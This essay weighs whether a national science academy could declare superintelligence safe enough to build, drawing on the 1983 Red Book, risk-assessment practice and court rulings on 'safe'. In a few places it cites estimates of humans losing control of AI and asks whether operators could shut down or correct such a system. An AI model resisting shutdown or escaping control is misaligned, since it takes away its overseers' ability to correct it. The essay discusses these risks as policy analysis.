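# Can a science academy rule that superintelligence is safe enough to build? Risk assessment and acceptable risk

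## The proposed ban, its conditions and the role of science academies

Superintelligence usually means artificial intelligence (AI) that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Many leading AI companies explicitly aim to build it. Some scientists and public figures want governments to ban its development until researchers broadly agree that it can proceed safely. Someone would then have to judge when researchers had agreed. National academies of science, the bodies of elected scientists that governments consult on technical matters, are an obvious candidate. Whether an academy could make that ruling depends on how far "safe enough" is a scientific finding rather than a decision about which risks people should bear.

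### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known proposal for such a ban is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on October 22, 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from new technology. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" and set two conditions for lifting it. The first is a "broad scientific consensus" that development "will be done safely and controllably". The second is "strong public buy-in". A preamble defines superintelligence as above and lists the fears behind the call, which range from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to human extinction.

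Definitions of superintelligence vary. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the launch press release as the institute reposted it the following March, defines it more loosely as AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. A system that beat everyone at mathematics, law and programming but was poor at long-term planning might meet this definition but not the stricter one.

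More than 700 people had signed the statement by the day of its launch, according to Daily Sabah's *Prince Harry, Meghan join hundreds urging AI superintelligence ban*. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for their work on AI, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. The signatories' politics were unusually varied. *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* (O'Brien, 2025) lists the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck alongside Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Evangelical leaders and a papal adviser on AI also signed. The count on the statement's page later reached 71,390, including 5,000 signatures from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

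The signatories had different concerns. In *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Shapira hosted a debate between Max Tegmark, the institute's president, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who opposes the ban. Tegmark said that Mullen saw loss of control over AI as a threat to national security, that Bannon worried about workers left dependent on handouts, and that the religious signatories feared for human dignity. If a panel found that superintelligence could be controlled, its finding would address Mullen's concern but not Bannon's.

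The Future of Life Institute also commissioned a poll relevant to both conditions, reported in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 US adults between September 29 and October 5, 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Sixty-four percent opposed developing "superhuman AI" under current conditions, including 30% who thought nobody should ever develop it. Hardin presents the whole 64% as wanting to wait for scientific agreement on safety, but a finding of safety might satisfy only about 34% of adults, besides the 16% who were already content for development to go ahead.

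The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a poll that asked who should determine "whether and how" to develop advanced AI. International scientific organizations came first, with national regulators a close second, and about half of adults favored scientific organizations of some kind. An academy would therefore probably start with some goodwill, although the poll's sponsor was campaigning for a ban and respondents read a short account of the controversy before they answered. The question also didn't separate estimating the danger from making the decision, so people who chose scientists may have wanted them to do either or both.

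### The missing judge

The institute did not specify, in the statement or the press release, who would judge whether there was "broad scientific consensus" or how it would be established. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, reported in its newsletter that critics immediately noticed the lack of detail. Tegmark replied in the debate that the vagueness was "not a bug, but a feature". Elsewhere he has argued that campaigners could rightly call for a ban on child labor before anyone had defined "child" or "labor". On this view, the statement was meant to show that many people want a restriction, and experts in drafting laws would work out the terms afterward.

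Tegmark sketched a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Companies would measure the benefits and harms of a system, and independent experts with no money at stake would decide whether it was a net gain for the public. Those experts would have to weigh one group's benefits against another group's losses, which goes far beyond reporting what scientists believe.

Ball's objections in Shapira show how much depends on the question such a body is asked. He said he would not be worried if the nine justices of the Supreme Court voted on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, because he expects they would find that none was. But he thought a body that included union representatives and could consider job losses might block a system that did a great deal of good. He also argued that researchers cannot find out whether superintelligence is safe by speculation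 alone and would have to build at least large parts of it. On this view, a strict ban could prevent researchers from gathering the evidence needed to lift the ban, or reserve that research for a single sanctioned group.

Others have suggested expert panels that come closer to the role. The closest is in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), which studies how countries might wind down a treaty restricting AI. In one of its options, the signatories appoint a council of AI safety experts and relax the limits only with the council's approval. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that researchers use NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, to form a consensus for policymakers, and it takes seriously the objection that the field is too fragmented for the attempt to be worthwhile. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Mustafa Suleyman,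 a cofounder of DeepMind, had earlier proposed an International Panel on AI Safety modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, according to ITIF's *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023). Their panel would have built consensus, but their proposal did not include a ban.

Detailed plans for a ban mostly leave the decision with governments. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes a council led by the United States and China, and *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar) proposes a new federal agency with an expert advisory board. According to Congress.wiki's *Ensuring safe and ethical AI development through SAFE AI research grants*, one bill in Congress would have the National Academy of Sciences write guiding principles for AI research and design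 a grant program, but that is far from ruling on superintelligence.

No known proposal gives a national academy the task of declaring that the scientific condition has been met. This hypothetical role is still useful to examine because academies have an established procedure for turning expert opinions into an official finding.

### How an academy reaches a finding

A national academy is a self-governing body of scientists elected by their peers. It advises the government, often through expert committees. Britain's is the Royal Society. The United States has three, for science, engineering and medicine, which operate together as the National Academies. Their most formal kind of advice is the consensus study. EPA (2016), a US Environmental Protection Agency document, describes the study process in four stages.

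A National Academies study begins with a sponsor, often a federal agency, that wants a question answered. Academy staff and board members work with the sponsor to write a "statement of task", which sets the study's questions and limits and guides the choice of experts. According to an archived National Academies page, the executive committee of the governing board must approve the task, the work plan and the budget. For superintelligence, this would be the most consequential stage, because the committee must stay within the task it is given. Estimating the chance that humans lose control of a certain type of system is a technical task, though a very hard one, and it differs from deciding whether the system is safe enough.

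The academies then appoint a temporary committee that has the right knowledge and a balance of perspectives. Its members are volunteers, among the roughly 6,000 experts who work on academy projects each year, many of whom are not elected academy members. The committee gathers information, deliberates and drafts a report.

In the last step, outside experts whose identities the committee does not know review the draft, which they receive with the statement of task. Under the National Academies' review guidelines, they are to consider whether the evidence and arguments are sound and whether the report fulfills its task, not whether they agree with the findings. One or two other experts judge the committee's response to the reviews. The sponsor and the public see no findings until this process is over. The finished report then represents the academies' own position on the task, according to the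 front matter of the National Academies' *Optimizing the Process for Establishing the Dietary Guidelines for Americans* (2017).

The "consensus" in a consensus study is agreement within the committee, whereas the Statement on Superintelligence calls for agreement across the scientific community. A few well-chosen specialists can agree while their field remains split, so a unanimous report would be good evidence of a broad consensus but not proof of one. A committee could survey opinion across the field, but a sponsor would have to ask for that.

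*Principles and practices that guide our work* also commits the National Academies to refusing projects "for which an evidence base is insufficient" and to avoiding those that would require them to make value judgments. The review guidelines are a little more permissive. They allow a report's conclusions to rest mainly on value judgments or on the committee's collective opinion, provided that the report acknowledges this and gives adequate reasons. The two documents are compatible if some value judgments are unavoidable in a study but should not be its purpose. The academies could turn down a request to declare superintelligence safe enough before a committee met, either because the evidence is thin or because the answer would require a value judgment.

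The academies have a rule against revising a published report when the science changes, though they may begin a new study. A finding that superintelligence was safe would therefore describe the evidence at one date. Because the field moves so fast, governments that relied on the finding later would need a way to ask for a new assessment.

### The academies' work on AI up to late 2026

*How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety*, which Kearney wrote for the National Academies in September 2026, surveys their main work on AI. In 2024 the National Academy of Sciences convened a group on how researchers can use AI responsibly while keeping to scientific norms. In 2025 the National Academies published two consensus studies, one on AI and the future of work and the other on the benefits and dangers of AI in biotechnology, including its possible misuse. In 2026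 a "rapid expert consultation", a quicker form of advice, examined what recent advances in AI mean for cybersecurity.

Kearney does not mention superintelligence, and none of the projects in the survey set out to judge whether anyone could build it safely. The survey covers only selected highlights, so it cannot rule out a passing discussion elsewhere in the academies' work. But a formal verdict would very likely have appeared in an article about AI safety written to display that work. The academies have studied particular uses of AI in laboratories, workplaces and computer networks, where committees could draw on existing systems and experience in the fields concerned. To rule on superintelligence, they would have to assess a kind of system that nobody has yet been able to observe.

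### Three separate questions

Suppose an engineer inspects an old bridge for a town and estimates that it has a 1-in-5,000 chance of collapsing in the coming year, and that a collapse at rush hour would kill about twenty people. Other engineers can check this estimate and may find it wrong. But even a perfect estimate would not settle whether the risk is tolerable. People who need the bridge to reach the only hospital might accept those odds and people with another route might refuse them, without either group making an engineering mistake.

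The town council must still decide whether to open the bridge. It might keep the bridge closed even if it is safe enough, because a better one will be ready next month. Or, if a flood has closed the other road, it might let ambulances cross even though it considers the bridge too dangerous for ordinary traffic.

The same three questions arise for superintelligence. How likely is a catastrophe, and how bad would it be? What is the highest probability of such a catastrophe that people should accept in return for the benefits? And should governments lift the ban? The Red Book, a 1983 US report, called estimating likelihood and severity "risk assessment", and placed both judging acceptable risk and choosing a response under "risk management".

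Separating risk assessment from acceptable risk clarifies much of the argument over the statement. Tegmark put the chance of losing control of superintelligence at over 90% if governments impose no regulation. Ball put the chance that AI systems take over and kill large numbers of people at around 0.01%. These estimates are of slightly different events, but they are so far apart that the two men could agree on how much risk is acceptable and still disagree about a ban. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. That is a judgment about acceptable risk, which no experiment could confirm or refute, though most people would probably agree with it. The blogger Zvi signed the statement, but in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* he doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe. He thinks developers can at most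 reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and he accepts that some risk may be worth taking because never building superintelligence would also have large downsides.

People who agree on the size of the risk and on how much risk is acceptable could still disagree about the ban. Someone might believe the scientists' estimate and find the risk tolerable, but still want the ban kept because superintelligence would put people out of work or give its owners too much power. Some of the 30% of Americans who told the pollsters that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI may hold that view.

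## What the 1983 Red Book separated and what it left joined

The distinction between assessing a risk and managing it became standard through a 1983 report about chemicals that might cause cancer. *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* came from the National Research Council, which carries out studies for the US academies, and readers soon called it the Red Book after its cover. Its 14 authors worked in universities, consulting firms, a chemical company, a labor union and the National Cancer Institute, among other places. They separated the scientists' assessment from the decision about what to do, but openly left some policy inside the assessment.

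### Why Congress ordered the study

During the 1970s Congress gave federal agencies broad new powers over toxic substances, and new instruments detected chemicals at concentrations that earlier methods missed. Regulators soon suspected many chemicals of causing harm but had little evidence. Researchers had definitely linked fewer than 30 agents to cancer in people, while about 1,500 substances reportedly caused it in animals. Researchers had tested only about 7,000 of the more than 5 million known chemicals for any link to cancer.

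Agencies therefore had to act on inference. Exposed groups insisted that the government should not wait for conclusive proof. Manufacturers, who could say what a restriction would cost them, objected to weighing those costs against health benefits that rested on a series of assumptions. In his letter presenting the report, Frank Press, the council's chairman, listed saccharin, nitrites in food, formaldehyde in home insulation, asbestos and air pollutants among the disputed cases. Congress had already acted to keep saccharin on the market.

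The Supreme Court added to the pressure in 1980 by striking down the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's (OSHA) limit for benzene, which the agency had set under a policy of reducing workplace carcinogens as far as technology allowed. *If Cumulative Risk Assessment Is the Answer, What Is the Question?* recounts that the court did so because OSHA had not first shown that benzene posed a significant risk. The ruling gave agencies a strong reason to produce numerical estimates and made it matter more who produced them.

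Congress wanted to know whether agencies should separate the people who assess risks from the people who make policy, whether a single organization could assess risks for every agency, and whether all agencies could follow the same guidelines. The first two ideas came from reformers who feared that policy was distorting the science. *Organizational Arrangements for Risk Assessment*, the third chapter of the National Academies' report, identifies Arthur Kantrowitz's 1975 proposal for a "science court" as a forerunner. Under his proposal, scientists on each side of a dispute would cross-examine one another before impartial scientific judges, who would rule on the facts and make no policy recommendations.

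Two detailed plans followed. The American Industrial Health Council, an industry group, wanted a panel under the National Academy of Sciences, and agencies would have presumed the panel's findings valid unless someone rebutted them. Under Representative William Wampler's bill, H.R. 638, fifteen full-time scientists drawn from the academy's nominees would have settled disputed scientific questions within 90 days, and agencies would have had to accept their answers. A binding academy ruling on superintelligence would be close to Wampler's plan.

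The closest thing to a test of a science court had given the idea little support. The FDA had created "public boards of inquiry", panels of three independent scientists who heard evidence and reached a preliminary decision. By 1983 only one board had sat, to consider the sweetener aspartame. The parties argued at length over its members and procedures, and the process took more than a year. The board concluded that the FDA should not approve aspartame, but the head of the FDA overruled it. He questioned its scientific reasoning and corrected its interpretation of the legal criteria for approval. One case proves little, but approval was partly a legal question, on which the board's scientific expertise gave it no special authority.

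### The definitions and the four steps

*The Nature of Risk Assessment*, the first chapter of the National Academies' report, defines risk assessment as describing the harm that environmental hazards might do to human health. The description covers the kind and amount of harm, the people exposed and the uncertainty in the estimates, and can be in words as well as numbers. In risk management, officials compare and choose among possible regulations, using political, social, economic and engineering information as well as the assessment. According to the chapter, this choice "necessarily requires" value judgments. By these definitions, an academy that declared a risk acceptable would have moved from assessment into management, however good its estimate was.

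The committee divided an assessment into four steps, though an agency might not need all of them. In the first, hazard identification, assessors determine whether a substance can cause a given harm. Good studies of exposed people are the most convincing evidence, but they are scarce because cancers take years to appear and people encounter many chemicals at once, so assessors mostly rely on animal experiments. They may also use quick laboratory tests for genetic damage and comparisons with the molecular structure of known carcinogens, which are weaker evidence.

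In dose-response assessment, assessors work out how often the harm occurs at different doses. In the usual experiment of the time, researchers gave one group of rats or mice the highest dose the animals could tolerate, gave a second group half as much, and left a third unexposed. High doses make an effect easier to detect in a few hundred animals. But people usually encounter far smaller doses, so assessors have to extrapolate from high doses to low ones, as well as from rodents to humans.

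Exposure assessment covers how much of the substance reaches people, how often and for how long. The same solvent may be far more concentrated in a small closed room than outdoors, and children or pregnant women may be more vulnerable than the average adult. Assessors combine the results in the fourth step, risk characterization. For a carcinogen, they might estimate the number of extra cancers in a population and describe how uncertain that number is.

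### Inference options and the nitrosamine example

The committee did not think scientists could complete these steps from facts alone. It used the word "components" for the points in an assessment where the evidence is insufficient and someone has to make a judgment, and it counted 25 in hazard identification and 13 in dose-response assessment. At many of them, assessors can choose between two or more scientifically plausible assumptions, which the committee called inference options.

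Benign tumors are a simple example, since probably only some of them turn malignant. If assessors count every benign tumor in a rat study as evidence of cancer, the chemical will often look more dangerous than if they count only malignant ones. They must also decide how much weight to give a study that found no effect against one that found an effect, and whether to use data from the most sensitive species alone or combine several species. The committee called an option more "conservative" if it made assessors more likely to judge a substance a significant hazard.

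A single choice can have a large effect. The committee took an example from a 1981 academy study of a nitrosamine, a member of a family of chemicals that includes many carcinogens. Assessors had used three mathematical models to estimate the dose that would cause cancer in one rat in a million. In the one-hit model, a single damaging event can start a tumor. In the multistage model, a cell has to pass through a series of changes, and in the multihit model it has to suffer several hits. The estimated doses were 0.03 parts per billion under the one-hit model, 0.04 under the multistage model and 2.7 under the multihit model, so the highest was 90 times the lowest.

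Under the one-hit model, the extra risk of cancer at dose d is 1 − e^(−λd), where λ is the potency of the chemical. For very small doses this is almost exactly λd, so halving the dose halves the risk. A risk of one in a million at 0.03 parts per billion gives a λ of about 0.000033 per part per billion. If rats receive 1 part per billion, their risk under the one-hit model is therefore about 33 in a million. Under the multihit model it is below one in a million, because the dose is well under the 2.7 parts per billion at which that model gives a risk of one in a million. A regulator who would tolerate one extra cancer per million rats would forbid this exposure under the one-hit model and allow it under the multihit model, even though the acceptable risk is the same in both cases.

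(The committee's own comment on the example has the comparison backward. It describes the risk per unit of dose as lower under the one-hit and multistage models. If a smaller dose does the same harm, the risk per unit of dose is higher.)

Several models often fit the same animal data about equally well and diverge only at doses below those in the experiment. Nobody could run an experiment large enough to choose between them. The largest study on record in 1983 used 24,000 animals, and its designers aimed only to find the dose that raised the incidence of tumors by 1%, while regulators often worried about risks between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. On biological grounds, most specialists would have rejected a model in which risk stayed disproportionately high at low doses, because they could hardly imagine a mechanism for it. They could neither confirm nor dismiss the idea of a threshold, a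 dose below which a carcinogen does no harm.

The model was only one of many choices assessors had to make. They also had several ways to convert a rat's dose to a human one, and the committee noted that the calculated risk can vary by a factor of up to 35 depending on the method. If the differences from these two choices compounded, two competent teams could use the same rat data and propose human limits that differed about 3,000-fold.

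The committee named such choices "risk assessment policy" because assessors make them on both scientific and policy grounds. When the evidence favors no model, an assessor may choose the most cautious one to protect the public, perhaps without noticing that this is a policy choice. According to the National Academies, a scientist may experience the decision as informed scientific judgment, while a regulatory official sees it as a value judgment about how cautious to be. Philosophers argue more generally that values enter scientific findings, but the committee reached its view by examining the steps in cancer assessments.

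The Red Book concluded that risk assessment would always mix science and policy, but that assessors could identify most of the policy and state it openly. It was much stricter about policy that belongs to risk management. An agency could reasonably use cautious assumptions for every chemical, but it would corrupt its assessments if it used cautious assumptions for chemicals it wanted to ban and lenient ones for economically important chemicals. The committee warned that an assessment would lose its credibility if the agency even appeared to do this.

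This safeguard would be harder to apply to superintelligence. A rule about benign tumors applies to hundreds of chemicals, and the people who write it cannot know which companies it will help. A rule for filling gaps in the evidence about superintelligence might affect only one decision, and everyone writing it could see which verdict it favored. Governments could reduce this problem, but not remove it, by settling the rules before any company had a system to submit.

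### What the committee recommended

The report's last chapter, the National Academies' *Recommendations*, contains the committee's ten recommendations. The first was that agencies maintain "a clear conceptual distinction" between assessing risks and considering what to do about them. The committee included both "scientific findings and policy judgments" in the assessment, and asked agencies to distinguish them from the political, economic and technical considerations that shape a regulation.

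Most of the other recommendations were meant to keep this distinction visible. Before a major decision, an agency should write a full assessment that shows which inference options it used and why, and independent scientists should review it. The committee did not want the reviewers' criticisms to bind the agency, because an agency has to answer for its own actions, but it expected that an agency would usually revise its assessment in response to serious criticism.

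The committee also wanted written guidelines that every agency would follow when the evidence was insufficient. For each component, the guidelines would name a default option, which assessors would use unless they had specific scientific evidence for a different one. A board of experts would draft the guidelines and explain how well the science supported each option. Government agencies would then invite public comment and make the final choice, because the committee thought this was the responsibility of elected or appointed officials.

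The committee's members disagreed about what the board should do when scientists had not settled on an option. Some thought it should still recommend the one it found most convincing, as long as it labeled the recommendation as its own judgment. Others replied that this would suggest certainty that did not exist and would lead the scientists to improperly recommend policy. The committee recorded the disagreement in a footnote without resolving it. An academy committee on superintelligence would face the same disagreement about nearly every important assumption, because there is so much less evidence.

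Reformers' proposals to move risk assessment out of the regulatory agencies had prompted the study, and the committee advised against the move. Its survey found no clear evidence that separate organizations produced better assessments, and it found practical problems with separation. One separate federal institute wrote scientific documents for OSHA but chose its topics with little regard for what OSHA planned to regulate. Assessors also need to know which policies are under consideration, since each would lead to different exposures, and officials need to hear directly from assessors how weak the evidence is.

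The committee's deeper objection to a separate assessment body was that assessment itself contains policy choices. Moving assessment elsewhere would move those choices along with the science, the National Academies argued, and the new organization would then have to become politically accountable. The same objection applies to an academy that rules on superintelligence, because it would bring its own policy choices into the assessment and voters could not remove its members.

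The Red Book committee's evidence included the academies' own record. Regulators had often asked National Research Council committees to assess chemicals, but those committees had no common guidelines. Their methods varied, and some did not explain how they had reached their conclusions, which blurred the line between science and policy. The Red Book committee did not think the earlier committees should have followed rigid rules, since agencies had asked them for independent judgment.

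It also compared two large reviews of medicines. In 1966 the council set up about 30 panels to judge whether older prescription drugs worked. The panels met in private and often explained a rating in only a paragraph or two. The committee called the results "verdicts, rather than documented evaluations". The FDA accepted most of the ratings and manufacturers usually complied, but they often used every legal means to fight a decision on an important product. From 1972 the FDA ran its own review of nonprescription drugs, with 17 panels that met in public 522 times and wrote reports that sometimes ran to 1,000 pages or more. People generally accepted those assessments, and the committee attributed this to the public debate and thorough documentation. Companies that stood to make or lose a fortune on superintelligence would have every reason to contest an unexplained ruling on whether it was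 safe.

The committee wanted the academies to have a permanent role. Its last recommendation was a Board on Risk Assessment Methods, which would draft the guidelines, follow the science behind them and identify the most needed research. The committee proposed placing the board within the academies, mainly because of their scientific standing, independence from government and experience with policy studies. Members would include toxicologists and statisticians, with some experts in law, ethics and the social sciences. The committee stressed that the board would not assess individual chemicals, review such assessments or settle disputes about them. An academy that followed this model for superintelligence would advise on how to estimate the risk and leave both the estimate and the decision to a public agency.

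Press noted in his letter that the academies had not agreed to host such a board and would consider any request afresh. They later set up a related one, the board on environmental studies and toxicology, which the Society for Risk Analysis' *RISK newsletter* (2003) credits to the Red Book.

### How the distinction came to look like a wall

The habit of separating the science of risk from the policy was older than the Red Book, though later summaries often attribute the separation to the report. According to EPA's history of its own practice, its early guidelines on cancer risk recommended analyzing health data independently of economic effects. Readers who knew this could easily take the report's "clear conceptual distinction" to mean that scientists and regulators should stay away from each other.

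Two members of the committee publicly objected to this reading. Warner North, a specialist in decision analysis, told an academy workshop that the report had "advocated conceptual distinction, not separation". According to the summary of his talk in the National Research Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993), he said that practice had arguably gone too far in separating assessment from management. He quoted the committee's statement that the two interact and that communication should run in both directions. He also complained that agencies kept using simple default assumptions in major decisions, although the guidelines allowed better scientific arguments to replace them.

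Franklin Mirer, who had joined the committee from the United Auto Workers union, agreed with North that the committee had not asked for a wall between risk assessment and risk management, and the text of the report supports them. But North wanted agencies to depart from their default assumptions more often, while Mirer worried that such departures could delay protection. In *Distortions of the 'Mis-Read' Book*, Mirer (2003) recalled that the committee's main job had been to judge plans for adding procedure to a system that was already slow to protect people from chemicals, and that it had rejected them. He argued that opponents of regulation later used the committee's long discussion of alternatives to defaults to demand ever more elaborate assessments.

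A strict separation can also leave nobody comparing the policy options. Hattis and Goble (2003) wrote in *The Red Book, Risk Assessment, and Policy Analysis* that decision analysis, which compares the expected good and bad consequences of each policy, had spent a "long exile" from the center of discussions about risk, though they thought it might be returning. For superintelligence, such an analysis would have to cover the consequences of both keeping and lifting a ban.

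### The 1994 and 2009 revisions

The academies returned to the subject several times. *Key Elements for Judging the Quality of a Risk Assessment* traces the series of reports that began with the Red Book and describes how attention gradually widened to more parts of the process. Two of the later reports changed the scheme most.

In *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994), published eleven years after the Red Book, an academy committee reviewed how EPA assessed toxic air pollutants. The committee accepted default options as a reasonable way to deal with uncertainty, but found that EPA had not always made clear when it was using a default or what its scientific and policy reasons were. It asked for clearer criteria for departing from defaults, but its members could not agree on what those criteria should be. Some would have kept a cautious assumption until there was strong evidence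 against it, while others would have given more weight to the best current science, even when it was incomplete.

*Science and Decisions* (2009) kept the four steps and repeated that officials' preferences must not sway the results, but it recommended that officials, assessors and affected people begin by discussing the decision they faced and the options for reducing the risk. The academies' 1996 report *Understanding Risk* had moved in the same direction. Assessors would then estimate how each option would alter the risk, in only as much detail as the decision required. For superintelligence, they might compare the risks under an indefinite ban, a supervised research program and open competition among companies, which would be more useful than a single figure for "the risk of superintelligence".

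The 2009 committee also thought many assessments were too narrow. According to *The Role of Cumulative Risk Assessment in Decisions about Environmental Justice*, the committee noted growing concern, especially in polluted communities, that assessors examined one chemical at a time and missed the combined effect of many chemicals and other sources of stress. It warned that risk assessment could become irrelevant to many decisions if this continued.

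It also identified unwritten assumptions. When agencies had no data on a chemical, they often left it out of their calculations, which amounted to treating its risk as zero. The committee called these assumptions "missing defaults" and asked EPA to replace them with explicit ones. An academy panel could make the same mistake with superintelligence if it left out a possible way of losing control because nobody had studied it. Its estimate would then include an unstated assumption that this risk was zero.

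## What the words "safe enough" assert

The Red Book committee treated judging whether a risk is acceptable as part of risk management. Seven years earlier, William Lowrance's *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976) had made that judgment part of the definition of "safe". By his definition, anyone who calls superintelligence safe is taking a position on how much risk people should bear, even if they mean only to report facts.

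### Lowrance's definition and the alternatives

"A thing is safe if its risks are judged to be acceptable," Lowrance wrote in a passage quoted in Open Casebook's *What does "safe" mean?*, a chapter of a law textbook. He held that measuring a risk is scientific, while judging whether it is acceptable is "a normative, political activity". The Red Book later drew much the same line. Harold Davis (1976) concluded in *Public safety*, a Physics Today editorial about Lowrance's book, that scientists and engineers can estimate risk but cannot evaluate safety. Lowrance's reasoning is an argument against letting a science academy rule on safety, though he did his study under the auspices of the National Academy of Sciences.

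The word "judged" in the definition makes safety depend on what people believe. Builders once judged the risks of asbestos acceptable, but it would be odd to say that asbestos was safe until they changed their minds. The definition works better if a thing is safe when its risks really are acceptable, whatever people believe. That leaves open who should decide, and for a dangerous workplace the textbook's candidates include the employer, the worker, the union, the regulator, the courts and Congress.

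The main alternative is the absolute sense, in which "safe" means free of risk. The philosophers Niklas Möller, Sven Ove Hansson and Martin Peterson hold that people use both an absolute concept of safety and a relative one. The absolute concept would make an academy's task easier in one respect, because whether any risk remains is a question of fact, but the answer would always be yes. According to an international standards guide quoted in EHS Today's *On Acceptable Risk*, some risk always remains and products can be only relatively safe. If the Statement on Superintelligence used "safely" in the absolute sense, its conditions for lifting the ban would be pointless, because nobody could ever meet them. The signatory Zvi asks for a very low risk but "not zero".

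Everyday speech also gives some support to the relative sense. *The Concepts of Risk, Safety, and Security* (Boholm, Möller and Hansson, 2015) found that people often say "safer" and "riskier", which counts against treating safety as all-or-nothing. This evidence is only suggestive, because people also say that one line is straighter than another, even though a perfectly straight line has no bends.

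Even in the relative sense, "safe" seems to evaluate as well as describe, just as someone who calls an act cruel both reports that it caused suffering and condemns it. According to Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, safety is about avoiding events that it is morally right to avoid. *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* similarly calls risk "essentially value-laden". People speak of the risk of losing a lottery but hardly ever of the risk of winning it. This evaluation is harmless for human extinction, which almost everyone agrees would be bad. People are less likely to agree about a future in which machines do all paid work.

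A more serious objection to Lowrance is that acceptability takes benefits into account, while safety apparently does not. A dying patient may reasonably accept an operation that kills half of those who have it, but nobody would call the operation safe. The objection has less force against the phrase "safe enough", because how much safety is enough may depend on what the risk is for. But it shows that an academy could properly give different answers when asked whether superintelligence is "safe" and whether its risks are "acceptable".

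Safety also seems to depend on how good the evidence is. Hansson imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. The calculated chance of sinking is so small that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life they would be expected to save. He argues that a good engineer should fit lifeboats anyway, because the calculation may be wrong. *Safety and decision-making* (2006), a Stockholm doctoral thesis, likewise includes uncertainty about our knowledge in the concept of safety. On this view, a low estimate of the risk from superintelligence would not make it safe if the estimate rested on a poor understanding of the system.

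### "Safe" in American law

In the 1980 benzene case, which had added to the pressure for the Red Book, judges also had to define the word "safe". OSHA had cut the permitted concentration of benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Under the law, its standards had to be "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". Writing for four of the nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court, John Paul Stevens concluded that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", and that a workplace is unsafe only if it poses a significant risk of harm. He observed that few people would call driving a car or breathing city air unsafe, though both carry some risk.

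Stevens illustrated the word "significant" with two examples. A one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, but a reasonable person might well find a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly inhaling gasoline vapors significant. The second risk is a million times the first, and Stevens left OSHA to decide where between them to draw the line.

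The risk actually in dispute fell inside that gap. An industry witness had calculated that the existing limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. That is about one death per 90,000 workers a year, or roughly one in 2,000 over a 45-year career. OSHA rejected the calculation, and Stevens could not tell why. The agency might have expected the stricter limit to save more lives than that, thought that saving two lives every six years was reason enough, or believed that the law required the lowest feasible limit whatever the number. More data could have tested whether the stricter limit would save more lives, but not whether saving two was reason enough.

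Most of the justices agreed on this division, though they disagreed about almost everything else in the case. Thurgood Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, argued that facts can at most define a risk statistically and cannot alone settle whether it is tolerable. Stevens replied in a footnote, "We agree", and added that a finding that a risk is significant would rest largely on policy. Two other justices joined that part of his opinion, so seven of the nine accepted that "safe" contains a policy judgment.

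In discussing the case, a later report by the National Academies explains why a workplace can be riskier than other places and still count as safe. Workers earn income from their jobs, so regulators presume they will accept more risk than people who gain little or nothing. Superintelligence could endanger everyone, including people who never used it and received none of the wealth it created.

The Clean Air Act tells the EPA to set air quality standards that are "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". Industry groups wanted the agency to consider the cost of compliance. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Assns., Inc.* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that it could not, because Congress had left costs to later decisions about how and when to meet the standards. A legislature can therefore ask for a judgment of safety that ignores part of what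 Lowrance's "acceptable" would normally include.

Even without considering costs, the EPA could not set the standard on science alone. The challengers pointed out that ozone and fine particles do some harm at any concentration above zero, so the agency had to decide how much harm was too much. The court ruled that Congress could leave that decision to the agency. In a separate opinion, Justice Stephen Breyer noted that people call football equipment "safe" at a level of risk that would make drinking water "unsafe". He thought the EPA could consider how much of a particular risk the public ordinarily tolerates in its context. An academy judging superintelligence would have no such tolerance to consult, because nobody has lived with the risk long enough to form one.

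### "It will be done safely and controllably"

The wording of the statement's scientific condition makes several separate claims, and computer scientists are experts on only some of them.

"Will be done" is a forecast of how people will behave. Showing that a careful team could build superintelligence safely, with ample time and thorough testing, would not establish that developers competing with one another would take the same care. Safety measures can also change behavior. Hansson notes that drivers with better brakes have driven faster or braked later, and he argues that engineers cannot put meaningful probabilities on such reactions to untested designs. An academy would need economists, political scientists and people who know the companies, and it would have to know which rules would replace the ban. It would also have to consider how many projects there would be. If governments allowed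 ten independent projects, each with a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, the combined chance would be about one in 100,000.

"Controllably" looks mostly descriptive. Investigators could ask whether operators can shut a system down, correct its goals or keep it out of a network. They would still need to know how reliable the control must be. A shutdown command that works 999 times in 1,000 might be good enough for a customer service program, but not for a system that could cause a catastrophe the one time the command failed. Control also does not guarantee safety. A superintelligence that perfectly obeyed a dictator would be controllable, but it could cause the loss of freedom that Hardin lists among the dangers.

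"Safely" requires both an acceptable level of risk and a list of harms to be safe against. Hansson uses bridges to show how the list can vary. People expect a bridge's designer to prevent a collapse, but usually don't hold them responsible for crimes committed in the dark spaces underneath or for people who jump. If one committee on superintelligence considered only human extinction and another also considered mass unemployment, they could reach opposite verdicts from the same evidence.

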